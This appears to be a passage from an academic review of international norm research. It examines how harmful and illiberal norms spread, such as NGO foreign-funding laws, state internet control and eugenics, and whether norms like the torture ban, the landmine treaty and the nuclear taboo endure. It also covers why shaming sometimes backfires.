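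Even Carpenter's example of a neglected issue, children fathered by foreign soldiers, has since received some attention. *Governing the global agenda* (Carpenter 2012) recounts how activists from several countries met in Cologne in December 2006 to discuss these children. In 2019 the Security Council mentioned children born of sexual violence in a resolution on conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report on them. This is still far from a norm that governments follow, but a scholar choosing cases today might no longer call the issue neglected.

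Carpenter may have contributed to this change herself. While working on her book, she concluded in a blog post, *Kingdonian Activism?*, that her research was affecting the process she was studying. Asking 29 influential people about an issue that none of them had raised was likely to draw their attention to it. This is an unusual problem for research on neglected causes, since studying a cause may make it less neglected.

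Failure can also leave a cause worse off. Losing a vote or a court case may set a precedent for the other side and make potential allies reluctant to try again. American Prohibition has been a standard argument against strict alcohol laws since its repeal in 1933.

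## How do illiberal and harmful norms spread?

Almost all the failed campaigns that scholars have studied had humane aims, so these cases cannot show whether harmful norms spread in the same way as admired ones, or more easily. To find out, scholars need a standard for harm that goes beyond their own sympathies, since the people who promote a norm never think it is bad.

### What makes a norm harmful?

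In a 2018 article, the philosopher John Thrasher proposed a test for bad norms, such as those that demand revenge or honour killings. The test is to ask what social problem a norm deals with, and then compare it with other norms that people could realistically adopt. By this test, a norm of revenge may be useful where there are no police, because it deters attacks, but it is worse than the alternative where courts can deter attacks with less bloodshed.

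The test works best when people agree on the problem. A government that cuts off foreign money to its critics may say it is preventing foreign interference, while the critics say it is trying to silence them. If the government's real aim is to stay in power, the rule may serve that aim better than any alternative and still harm almost everyone else. An observer therefore has to decide whose problem counts, which brings back some of the moral disagreement that Thrasher hoped to avoid.

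It is easier to tell whether a norm is illiberal than whether it is harmful, because the first depends on whether it restricts freedoms such as speech and association. But illiberal norms are not always harmful. For example, rules against sharing images of child abuse restrict speech, but few people object to them.

People with liberal sympathies have also promoted harmful norms. In the early twentieth century, many progressive reformers believed that governments should sterilize people they considered unfit to have children. Indiana passed the first such law in 1907, and about 30 American states eventually had one. Denmark passed a sterilization law in 1929 and Nazi Germany in 1933, and German doctors sterilized about 400,000 people. The movement had all the features that Finnemore and Sikkink found in successful campaigns. Its leaders were committed and often well-meaning, and they met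 at international congresses. One American leader, Harry Laughlin, published a model law that influenced the German one.

### State control of the internet

Authoritarian governments now promote their own norms. The political scientist Alexander Cooley described in 2015 how they were countering democratic norms with three ideas: that state security comes before individual rights, that each civilization has its own political values, and that traditional values need protection. All three are hard to attack because they have respectable versions. Western governments also put security first after the attacks of September 2001, and most people agree that cultural differences deserve some respect. Cooley also noted that authoritarian governments had their own regional organisations, some of which sent friendly observers to praise flawed elections, so a government accused of rigging a vote could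 reply with a favourable report.

*Content control contestations* (Flonk, 2021) examines one of these norms, that governments should control what people read and publish online. Russia and China promote it under the name "information security". The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which links them with several Central Asian states, defines the term so broadly that any information harmful to a country's political or social system counts as a threat.

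Flonk distinguishes two strategies that Russia and China use to spread the norm. In socialization, they draw other governments into a shared practice through praise, training and joint operations. In persuasion, they argue for the norm, often by linking it to accepted principles such as sovereignty or by presenting online content as a danger to security. She expected more socialization in regional bodies, whose members already think alike, and more persuasion in global ones. To test this, she coded 2,533 passages in 152 documents from 2009 to 2019.

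| Organisation | Socialization | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Security Treaty Organization (a Russian-led alliance) | 63% | 37% |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 43% | 57% |
| BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) | 42% | 58% |
| United Nations | 20% | 80% |
| World Internet Conference (held yearly by China) | 20% | 80% |

Members of the Russian-led alliance have run joint operations since 2009 to find and suppress websites, and Russia has helped train their specialists. Officials in the regional bodies talked openly about preventing revolutions and fighting "the three evils" of terrorism, extremism and separatism. At the United Nations, Russian and Chinese officials talked instead about cybercrime and cyberterrorism, which Western governments also fear. They left "information security" vague enough for each government to interpret in its own way.

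The figures support Flonk's expectation only loosely. Persuasion accounted for most of the passages in two of the three regional bodies. She also counted references to the importance of regional cooperation as socialization, and regional organisations' documents are bound to contain more of these. A bigger limitation is that official statements show how governments promoted the norm, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Several Central Asian governments censored their citizens anyway and may have needed little encouragement. Flonk acknowledges that she did not examine material incentives, such as China's investment in other countries' communication networks.

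Russia and China have had mixed results in seeking support outside their own group. In 2011 they and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct on information security to the UN General Assembly, and in 2015 all six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation proposed a revised one. Neither won general support. In 2012, 89 countries backed a revised telecommunications treaty that Russia and China hoped would give governments a larger role in running the internet, but 55 countries, including the United States, opposed it. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime that Russia had long sought, although negotiators had dropped several online speech offences that Russia wanted.

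Democracies may also have helped the norm advance. In another part of her thesis, Flonk compared governments' requests to Google to remove content. Democracies made fewer requests to remove political content than autocracies did, but liberal democracies were more likely than the most closed autocracies to request removals on security grounds. This is partly because a closed autocracy can block Google and has less need to ask. Still, the finding may explain why Russia and China cite security when they address democracies.

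Flonk found no case in which Russia or China publicly shamed another government for allowing too much freedom online. She suggests that such criticism would harm diplomatic relations, that it is hard to shame anyone for permitting free speech, and that the accusers would be admitting to censorship. She concludes that naming and shaming may not suit illiberal norms. But governments use stigma for illiberal ends against organisations in their own countries.

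### Laws against foreign funding

Since the 1990s many governments have made it harder for nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) to receive money from abroad. Estimates of how many depend on what counts as a restriction and which countries are included. openDemocracy's *What drives crackdown on NGOs* counts 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2012. Chaudhry and Heiss report 69 countries for almost the same period, but they include milder rules, such as requiring the money to pass through a government bank.

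In *Contentions over World Culture*, Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer (2020) counted more than 60 countries that had passed laws limiting foreign funding. Using event history analysis of adoption between 1994 and 2015, they found that countries with links to illiberal or anti-Western international organisations were more likely to adopt such laws, and that adoption sped up as more countries passed them. Their results also supported earlier research that attributed the laws to domestic threats to governments. For instance, research described by openDemocracy found more crackdowns where countries received more foreign aid and faced competitive national elections.

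Governments may restrict NGOs because they are frightened or because they see others doing it. In *Illiberal norm diffusion*, Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020) tried to separate the two explanations. They recorded eleven kinds of legal restriction in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016, including burdensome registration, bans on political activity and limits on foreign money. Governments should have added restrictions after large protests in nearby countries if fear was the main cause, and after their neighbours added restrictions if it was imitation.

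The results favoured imitation. When a country's neighbours averaged one more restriction, the expected number in that country a year later was 1.5 to 2 times as high, depending on how Glasius and colleagues defined a neighbour. Large protests nearby had no detectable effect, although strikes had some effect in one version of the analysis. Faster growth in the number of NGOs went with slightly fewer restrictions, so governments were not simply reacting to that growth.

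Neighbours often have similar histories and problems, so they might pass similar laws without copying each other. To rule this out, Glasius and colleagues read 26 restrictive laws from the Middle East and Africa and found closely matching provisions in 20 of them. For example, Bahrain's 1989 law barred associations from taking foreign money and required official permission to send money abroad, but made an exception for sending books and leaflets. The same combination appeared in Oman's law in 2000 and later in those of Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates. Governments working separately are very unlikely to have all included the exception for books and leaflets.

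Yemen's rules of 2001 and Egypt's of 2002 describe the same procedure for approving a foreign organisation's activities, in five consecutive articles with the same deadlines. Yemen probably copied Egypt, even though its rules have the earlier date. Egypt's parliament had approved an almost identical law in 1999, but a court struck it down on procedural grounds, and Yemen seems to have copied it before Egypt could put it into force.

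Early adopters of these restrictions included Bangladesh, Nepal, Bolivia and Belarus, while Russia and China came later, as did Brazil and India. Bromley and colleagues attribute more of the spread to illiberal international organisations, but their study covers only foreign funding. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can learn in a regional organisation that a restriction is acceptable and take the wording from a neighbour. Governments sometimes copy internet rules from much farther away. AidData's *Innovators and Emulators* quotes an expert who described a recent Nicaraguan law on online content as essentially a copy of Russia's.

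Some of the laws also stigmatize the groups they regulate. In 2012 Russia ordered NGOs that took foreign money and engaged in political activity to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that suggests spying. Rutzen (2015) describes such laws as a way to stigmatize foreign-funded groups, and reports that limits on international funding made up 35 percent of the recent restrictions on civil society he had tracked. Kyrgyzstan passed a similar law in April 2024 and Georgia in May 2024. El Salvador followed in May 2025 with a law that also taxes foreign donations at 30 percent. Georgia's government passed a second, harsher law in 2025 and used a liberal country's example to make it look respectable, defending it as a copy of the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938.

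These governments shame NGOs by appealing to patriotism, which in many countries is an older and more popular value than freedom of association. Flonk is probably right that a government can hardly accuse another of allowing too much free speech. But it can easily accuse a human rights group of working for foreigners, and the group's supporters may then stay away even if the government never legally closes it.

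Such measures sometimes fail. Georgia's government withdrew its first foreign-agent bill in March 2023 after mass protests. In November 2024 Turkey's governing party withdrew a bill against "agents of influence", and Bulgaria's parliament rejected a foreign-agent bill in February 2025. Hungary repealed a 2017 law on foreign-funded groups after the European Union's top court ruled against it. Some of these defeats were short-lived. Georgia passed a foreign-agent law 14 months after withdrawing its first bill.

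The statistical studies cannot show how often this happens. Glasius and colleagues counted only laws that governments adopted, so research meant to correct the liberal bias has repeated the success bias. They also say that their sources, mostly reports by advocacy groups, probably over-represent countries with restrictions.

### Conservative networks

Private campaigners also promote conservative norms across borders. Clifford Bob's 2012 book on the global right wing examined networks that oppose gay rights and others that oppose gun control. At the United Nations, American Christian groups worked with the Vatican and Muslim governments in an alliance that critics called the "Baptist-burqa" network. Its members lobbied delegates, sought official accreditation and claimed to be defending human rights.

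The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, likewise joined shooting groups from other countries to oppose a UN campaign on small arms. The programme of action that governments agreed on in 2001 left out limits on civilian gun ownership after the United States refused to accept them. In 2005, 64 percent of Brazilian voters rejected a ban on selling guns to civilians, although early polls had shown strong support for it. Brazilian gun groups had received advice from the American lobby and had presented the vote as a matter of individual rights. But the advice may not have made much difference, because Brazil had its own gun industry and very high crime, and many voters did not trust the police to protect them.

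Bob's cases make successes harder to count, because conservative networks often want to stop a new norm, as antipreneurs do, and they win if nothing happens. Whether a scholar records the Brazilian vote as a failure or a success depends on whether they study the gun control campaign or the gun lobby. A right to own guns may well be harmful, but it is odd to call it illiberal, since it limits the state's power over individuals.

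These networks have also lost important votes. In 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, despite the National Rifle Association's opposition. The treaty's preamble does, however, acknowledge lawful gun ownership for sport. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council voted 23 to 18 to appoint an independent expert on violence and discrimination against gay and transgender people, which conservative governments had tried to prevent.

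### Two Islamic proposals at the United Nations

Gregorio Bettiza and Filippo Dionigi compared a success with a failure more directly. Both cases began with Muslim governments that wanted the United Nations to adopt a norm with religious roots. In 1998 Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, proposed a dialogue among civilizations in response to predictions that civilizations would clash. The United Nations made this dialogue its theme for 2001, and in 2005 it created a permanent body with a similar purpose, sponsored by Spain and Turkey.

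The other proposal was to condemn "defamation of religions". Pakistan introduced it in 1999 on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, an association of mainly Muslim states. UN bodies passed resolutions against such defamation for more than a decade, but support fell. The General Assembly approved one by 108 votes to 51 in 2007 and another by only 79 to 67 in 2010. In 2011 the organisation's members dropped the phrase and instead backed a resolution against intolerance towards people because of their religion.

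Bettiza and Dionigi explain the difference by arguing that religious norms spread through international institutions when their promoters can translate them into the mostly secular and liberal language those institutions use. Dialogue was easy to translate, but defamation was not, because human rights law protects people rather than beliefs and critics said the proposal would justify blasphemy laws.

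The comparison is useful because similar governments made both proposals in the same institution at about the same time. But governments could support dialogue without changing anything, while a rule against defaming religions would have required many of them to restrict speech. Dialogue may not even be a norm by Jurkovich's definition, because it requires no specific action and nobody could identify a violator. How little it required of governments may explain its success just as well as the language does.

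The defeated idea has since returned in a different form. In 2023, after protesters burned copies of the Quran in Sweden, the Human Rights Council voted 28 to 12 to urge governments to prevent and prosecute acts of religious hatred. Later that year, Denmark banned improper treatment of religious texts in public.

### A prohibition that did not suppress drugs

Drug prohibition is one of the most widely accepted norms in the world but has not achieved its aim. American missionaries and diplomats began pressing for international controls on opium in the early twentieth century. Governments signed a first treaty in 1912 and broader ones after the Second World War. By 2005, 180 states had joined the main treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. Sanchez Aviles and Ditry (2017), in *The global drug prohibition regime*, attribute the system to political decisions by a small group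 of powerful states, above all the United States, so persuasion alone does not explain how the norm spread.

Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, compared drug prohibition with other prohibitions, including those on piracy, slavery, counterfeiting and aircraft hijacking. He described five stages. In the first, people regard an activity as normal. In the second, campaigners and governments come to see it as evil. In the third, they press every state to ban it, and in the fourth, they get criminal laws and police cooperation in most of the world. In the fifth, the activity becomes rare. The prohibitions on piracy and slavery made much progress towards the fifth stage, but drug prohibition stopped at the fourth.

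Nadelmann thought the difference came mainly from the activities themselves, not from how well people had campaigned. Police have trouble suppressing an activity that needs few resources and little skill, is easy to hide and goes unreported, especially when demand is strong and customers will not accept a substitute. The drug trade meets all these conditions. Growers can produce cannabis or opium almost anywhere, and neither the buyer nor the seller wants to call the police. Pirates, by contrast, needed ships and safe harbours, and their victims complained.

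These conditions are more useful than most explanations of success because people can check them before a campaign begins. Nadelmann recognised that they can change with technology. They also concern whether a campaign can suppress an activity, not whether governments adopt a rule against it, so a campaign can persuade every government and still fail to stop the activity.

Drug prohibition has itself done serious harm. It hands a very profitable trade to criminals, who settle disputes by violence, and it has given governments an excuse for abuses. Police in the Philippines acknowledged killing more than 6,000 people in the anti-drug campaign that President Rodrigo Duterte began in 2016. In 2023, more than 300 million people worldwide used drugs covered by the treaties.

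Drug prohibition may reduce drug use even though many people still use drugs. *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009), a chapter by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), argues that most people in developing countries cannot afford street drugs because prohibition makes them scarce and expensive. It notes that the rate of cocaine use in the producing countries is less than half that in many European countries or the United States, and warns that this could change if traffickers could sell freely to poorer customers. UNODC was defending its own work, but the argument is plausible because many more people use alcohol and tobacco, which are legal.

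By Thrasher's test, drug prohibition is a bad norm only if some feasible alternative would work better. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, surveys how governments have relaxed bans on many products and services, and finds many alternatives besides full legalization, ranging between a complete ban and an open market. The best rule may therefore differ from one drug to another, so prohibition may be a good norm for some drugs and a harmful one for others.

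### Is the life-cycle model neutral?

Much of Finnemore and Sikkink's model applies whether a norm is good or bad. Laughlin, the gun lobby and the Russian government all promoted norms through organisations and tied them to values that people already held. Governments also copied one another's NGO laws, as the model predicts.

However, the NGO laws fit the model's first two stages badly. Glasius and colleagues found governments copying their neighbours, with little sign of an entrepreneur who persuaded them. There is also no obvious tipping point at one third of states. The number of restrictions started to climb in 1997, long before Bromley and colleagues' total was reached, and even that total was slightly under a third of the world's countries.

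Laws restricting NGOs may not express a norm in the full sense. Hardly anyone criticises a government for leaving its NGOs alone, so governments seem to be learning that they are permitted to restrict them rather than obliged to. A permission can spread when a few governments go first and suffer little for it. A prohibition is much harder to establish because it has to restrain even the governments that would gain most from ignoring it. The quick spread of restrictions on NGOs is therefore poor evidence that a new prohibition would spread as quickly.

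## Do stigmas last, and when do they backfire?

Lake complains that scholars study the rise of norms more than their decline. Fazal and Gunitsky make the same point in *How Norms Die*, an essay about the Trump administration's challenges to the global order. But research on norm erosion grew after 2001, when the United States began to torture prisoners.

### Can a norm die?

Before the attacks of September 2001, the ban on torture looked like one of the most secure norms in the world. The United States had joined the United Nations convention against torture in 1994. But after the attacks, the CIA waterboarded at least three prisoners. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure.

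In 2009 the political scientist Ryder McKeown argued that the torture norm was slowly dying. He described something like Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle in reverse. Officials he called norm revisionists first questioned the rule in private, then defended their position in public. Americans got used to debating torture, which few had thought was open to debate. If other governments followed, the norm could eventually lose its hold abroad too.

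*Death to Norms* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post on McKeown's article, objected that he relied too much on the American public's apathy. States hold each other to the norm against torture, so other governments' reactions matter more, and McKeown had little evidence about those. The norm also later fared better than he expected. President Obama ended the CIA programme in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse, but he did not do so in his first term. However, no senior official went to prison for the programme, which may make it easier to repeat.

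The norm against assassination has fared worse. *How Norms Die*, an article by the philosopher Christopher Kutz that shares its title with Fazal and Gunitsky's essay, considers the norms against assassination and torture, both of which had once seemed well internalized. President Ford banned political assassination in 1976, after Congress investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders. From 2002, presidents of both parties used drones to kill suspected terrorists outside recognized battlefields. Their lawyers said that killing an enemy fighter in an armed conflict is not assassination, so the ban is still in place but covers much less than many people had supposed.

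Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, whether the norm disappears or only changes depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are. People can reinterpret a vague norm to suit new circumstances but not a precise one, which therefore disappears if circumstances change enough. This is awkward for campaigners, who usually want a precise rule because it makes violators easier to identify.

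Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject most of these claims that norms have died. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring a formal declaration of war. They concluded that states had modified or replaced these norms, or that the norms had become obsolete. They argue that scholars who declare a norm dead wrongly treat it as separate from the larger structure of rules it belongs to, and wrongly take violations as proof that it has lost its force.

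The ban on torture shows why the larger structure matters. It belongs to both human rights law and the laws of war, and American officials renounced neither. They denied that their methods were torture, which would have been pointless if nobody still thought torture was wrong. The submarine rule also still had some influence after navies had abandoned it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it, but did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

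Formal declarations of war have nearly vanished, although governments are still expected to account for their use of force. The United Nations Charter requires states that fight in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. Fazal argues that as the laws of war grew more demanding, governments stopped declaring war partly to avoid admitting that those laws applied. If she is right, stricter laws of war weakened the older rule that states should declare war.

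Much of the disagreement is about the word "die". Percy and Sandholtz take it to mean that a norm ceases to exist in any form, and by that standard hardly any norm dies. The submarine rule survived in legal manuals in 1942, but that did nothing for sailors on merchant ships. Still, Percy and Sandholtz are right to advise looking at longer periods. Someone who judged the ban on torture in 2004 would have been too pessimistic.

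### The landmine ban near Russia

The 1997 landmine treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, is probably the most admired success in the literature on norms, and it's now a test of how long such successes last. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. The norm also seems to have restrained some governments outside the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States used banned mines only once in the decades after 1997, in Afghanistan in 2002.

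Then five members left within two months. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions, becoming the first state to withdraw from a multilateral treaty that bans a whole class of weapons.

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
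| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five countries border Russia and gave its behaviour as their reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a more dangerous future (Radio Canada International, *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

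Lithuania explained itself most fully when it left the cluster munitions treaty. The United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) reproduces its withdrawal notice, in which it said it had signed early hoping that every other state in the region would follow. Instead, Russia stayed out and used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Lithuania also argued that newer models leave fewer unexploded bomblets, the same defence that supporters of the weapon had used before the ban. Its commitment seems to have depended partly on what its neighbours did, although the treaty has no such condition.

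The treaties' own rules may partly explain the timing of the withdrawals. A state's withdrawal takes effect six months after it gives notice, but if the state is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters evidently wanted to stop governments from leaving when the rules mattered most. But the clause also gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Volker Türk, the head of the UN human rights office, said that joining such treaties in peacetime and leaving them under threat seriously undermines the laws of war (OHCHR, 2025).

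Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* notes that the treaty has no provision for suspension. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that at a meeting in Geneva that December, the members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine is still bound. Members were gentler with the five departing states, which had followed the rules for leaving, and many expressed regret and asked them to reconsider.

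Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Gwladys Fouche of Reuters that weakening commitments would make it easier for warring parties to use mines again "because it reduces the stigma". He added that Norway had advanced weapons and did not need mines to defend itself. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than six times as long, so the ban is a smaller sacrifice for Norway than it would be for Finland.

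The mine ban treaty had 166 members on 1 December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). After the five departures and Lebanon's accession in May 2026, it has 162. The cluster munitions treaty still has more than 110. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official announcement, *Lebanon joins global anti-landmine treaty*, quotes a claim that the stigma against mines "endures and continues to grow". Lebanon's accession is significant because the country had stayed out for years on security grounds. But the two countries that joined in 2025, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, were never likely to lay mines, and they hardly make up for the loss of Poland and Finland.

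Recent use of landmines is better evidence than casualty figures of whether the stigma has weakened. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists new use by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and only Ukraine is a member of the treaty. It also reports that landmines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Casualty figures don't settle the question, though. Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Myanmar never joined the treaty, and many of the Syrian victims were returning home to areas mined during the civil war.

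Panke and Petersohn's theory partly fits the landmine ban. The ban is about as precise as a norm can be, since members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". After Russia invaded Ukraine, the countries nearest Russia could not reinterpret the rule to allow mines, so they left. But the norm has not died, because its defenders still greatly outnumber its challengers. Percy and Sandholtz would probably say that it is changing into a norm that forbids careless use and allows responsible use, which Finland has promised. Even then, the campaigners will have lost a great deal, because they had persuaded governments that no use of the weapon was responsible.

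The five countries are better distinguished by what the ban came to make them give up than by weak commitment when they joined. Poland and Finland did not join the landmine treaty until 2012, which might suggest that the five had joined only to please their European partners. But late joining is not a reliable sign of weak commitment, since Lithuania was among the first to sign the cluster munitions treaty and was the first to leave it.

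### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and constructivists often credit this to the stigma against using them, the strongest stigma of all. In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior military officer, predicted in 1956 that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. Tannenwald argued in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) that the weapons did not become ordinary because a taboo developed against using them first.

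Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a belief that first use is wrong, not as the fact that nobody has used the weapons. She attributes its rise largely to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. The American government resisted every effort to ban nuclear use, which is hard to explain if the taboo simply served the interests of the powerful. The stalemate between the superpowers helped, but only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to emerge. Officials felt the taboo early on, and in 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told colleagues that it would have to be destroyed.

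Sceptics attribute the same record of non-use to deterrence and prudence. Leaders who fear nuclear retaliation don't need a taboo to hold them back. The best evidence for the taboo therefore comes from wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Even in those wars, a leader might hold back because the target has a nuclear-armed ally, because first use would encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons, or because conventional weapons would do the job.

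The Gulf War of 1991 shows how hard it is to separate these motives. Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, ordered a study of using nuclear weapons against Iraqi troops in the desert. He wrote in his memoirs that the results unnerved him and that he had the study destroyed. He also wrote that destroying a single division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which convinced him that they were impractical. A scholar could use the episode as evidence of a taboo or of a practical judgment.

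Allied opinion raises a similar problem. If a president rejects a nuclear strike because allies would be horrified, the president is weighing consequences, but the allies would be horrified only because they think the strike would be wrong. Non-use is therefore very weak evidence about motives, and a scholar who counts the years since 1945 as a success for the norm has assumed, without showing it, that the norm prevented nuclear use.

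### What the surveys found

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to measure the taboo directly. In an experiment published in 2013, they gave Americans a fictional news story about terrorists building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the story gave the same civilian death toll for both. The researchers varied only the chance of success. When both strikes had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was only 45 percent, about half preferred the nuclear one.

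Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many set it aside for a better chance of success. A taboo should make people refuse to consider that trade-off. Press and his colleagues concluded that the American public's aversion was weak.

In 2017, Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a much harsher choice. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and the United States invades. After 10,000 American soldiers have died, the president can either fight on to Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent did when it would kill two million. About 60 percent said they would approve if the president used it, whichever death toll they had read.

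In a third version, conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the ground war. The gap between 67 and 56 percent suggests nuclear weapons carry some stigma of their own. It also suggests the norm against killing civilians was weaker than most scholars had thought, at least among people imagining a war in which their own soldiers were dying.

Later studies have both supported and qualified these findings. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that many people in all four countries would support nuclear strikes. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran study in 2020 but also asked people about the ethics and law of targeting civilians. Most respondents thought such attacks were wrong, and those who were asked before reading the story were less willing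 to support the bombing. This suggests many people hold the norm but do not think of it unless something reminds them, as lawyers, journalists and opponents might in a real crisis.

In a 2018 article on the strength of the taboo, Tannenwald argued that survey answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what leaders would do, although she agreed that the taboo was under pressure. She had already written in 2005 that the taboo lies mainly in the international community and that countries need not have internalized it equally. Some evidence about decision-makers supports her. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War, in which officials and officers often played the leaders, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none.

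War games are also hypothetical, and Pauly's players may have hesitated for practical reasons. But the surveys undermine one popular explanation of the taboo, that leaders hold back because the public would never forgive them. If the Iran experiment is right, many Americans would support a president who used a nuclear weapon to save soldiers. Any restraint probably depends more on officials, officers and allies than on voters.

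### Stigma needs an audience

Stigma also depends on how its targets respond. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in 1963 that stigma is a relationship, because a trait is discrediting only to people who hold a certain idea of what is normal. Ayşe Zarakol applied this to states in her 2011 book *After Defeat*, a study of Turkey after the First World War, Japan after the Second and Russia after the Cold War. Stigma worked on all three because they wanted to belong. They had partly accepted a Western standard by which they were backward, and much of their foreign policy was an attempt to escape that label.

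In 2014, Rebecca Adler-Nissen described three ways states deal with stigma. One way is to accept the judgement and try to reform, as West Germany did after the Nazi period. Another is to reject it, as Austria did in 2000, when the far-right Freedom Party joined its government and the other 14 members of the European Union cut back diplomatic contacts. The Austrian government insisted it had done nothing wrong, and Austrians of various political views resented the measures. The other members ended them within eight months, with the party still in office.

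A third group turns the stigma into a source of pride. The United States treated Cuba as an outcast for decades, but Cuba's government presented this as proof of its courage and won over much of the world. Since 1992 the UN General Assembly has repeatedly voted by large majorities to condemn the American embargo, which makes the United States look isolated instead.

These are three well-known cases, and Adler-Nissen did not try to show how common each response is. Military defeat and occupation also gave Germany far stronger reasons to reform than disapproval alone could have. But the cases show that condemnation from a powerful group works only if the target cares what that group thinks, or at least needs something from it.

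### When shaming strengthens the practice

Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* compares two campaigns against harm to girls, which show how much the critic's identity can matter. Western missionaries campaigned against foot-binding in China from the 1870s, and Chinese reformers took up the cause because they thought the custom weakened the nation. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom declined quickly in the early twentieth century.

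In the 1920s, missionaries in Kenya campaigned against female circumcision among the Kikuyu, whose land British settlers had taken. In 1929 some missions required church members to renounce the practice. Many Kikuyu left the churches and founded their own schools, and nationalists defended circumcision as part of their people's identity. When local leaders in the nearby Meru district banned it in 1956, with colonial officials' support, many girls defied them by circumcising each other. Courts charged more than 2,000 people over the next three years. The campaigners in Kenya may have had as good a moral case as those in China, but they were asking people to side with their colonizers.

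Jack Snyder argued in 2020 that this kind of backlash happens because people who feel outsiders are insulting their group become angry and unite in defense, and leaders who benefit from the practice can use that anger. He considered criticism of a specific act less dangerous because people can regret an act without feeling that their whole culture is in disgrace. He therefore advised human rights groups to let respected local people lead and to avoid language that demeans a community. His argument resembles Lake's about moral criticism within the United States, but it relies more on research in social psychology than on measured effects of particular campaigns.

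Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, seems to have used foreign criticism in this way in 2014. Barack Obama had warned him not to sign a law imposing life imprisonment for some homosexual acts. Museveni signed it in front of foreign journalists, and his spokesman said he wanted to show Uganda's independence from Western pressure. A court struck the law down that year on procedural grounds, but Uganda passed a harsher one in 2023. Foreign criticism may have given Museveni more to gain from signing, but it did not create the support for the law, which was popular before Obama spoke.

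Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that such reactions depend on the relationship between critic and target. Criticism from a rival looks like an attempt to do harm, so leaders can gain support at home by defying it. Criticism from a friend is harder to dismiss, and ignoring it risks a valuable relationship. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found a similar pattern in a survey experiment in China, published in 2019. Respondents thought better of their country's record on women's rights when criticism of it came from the United States than when it came from the African Union. This may explain why Chinese state media often report American criticism even though they censor so much else.

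### When shaming works

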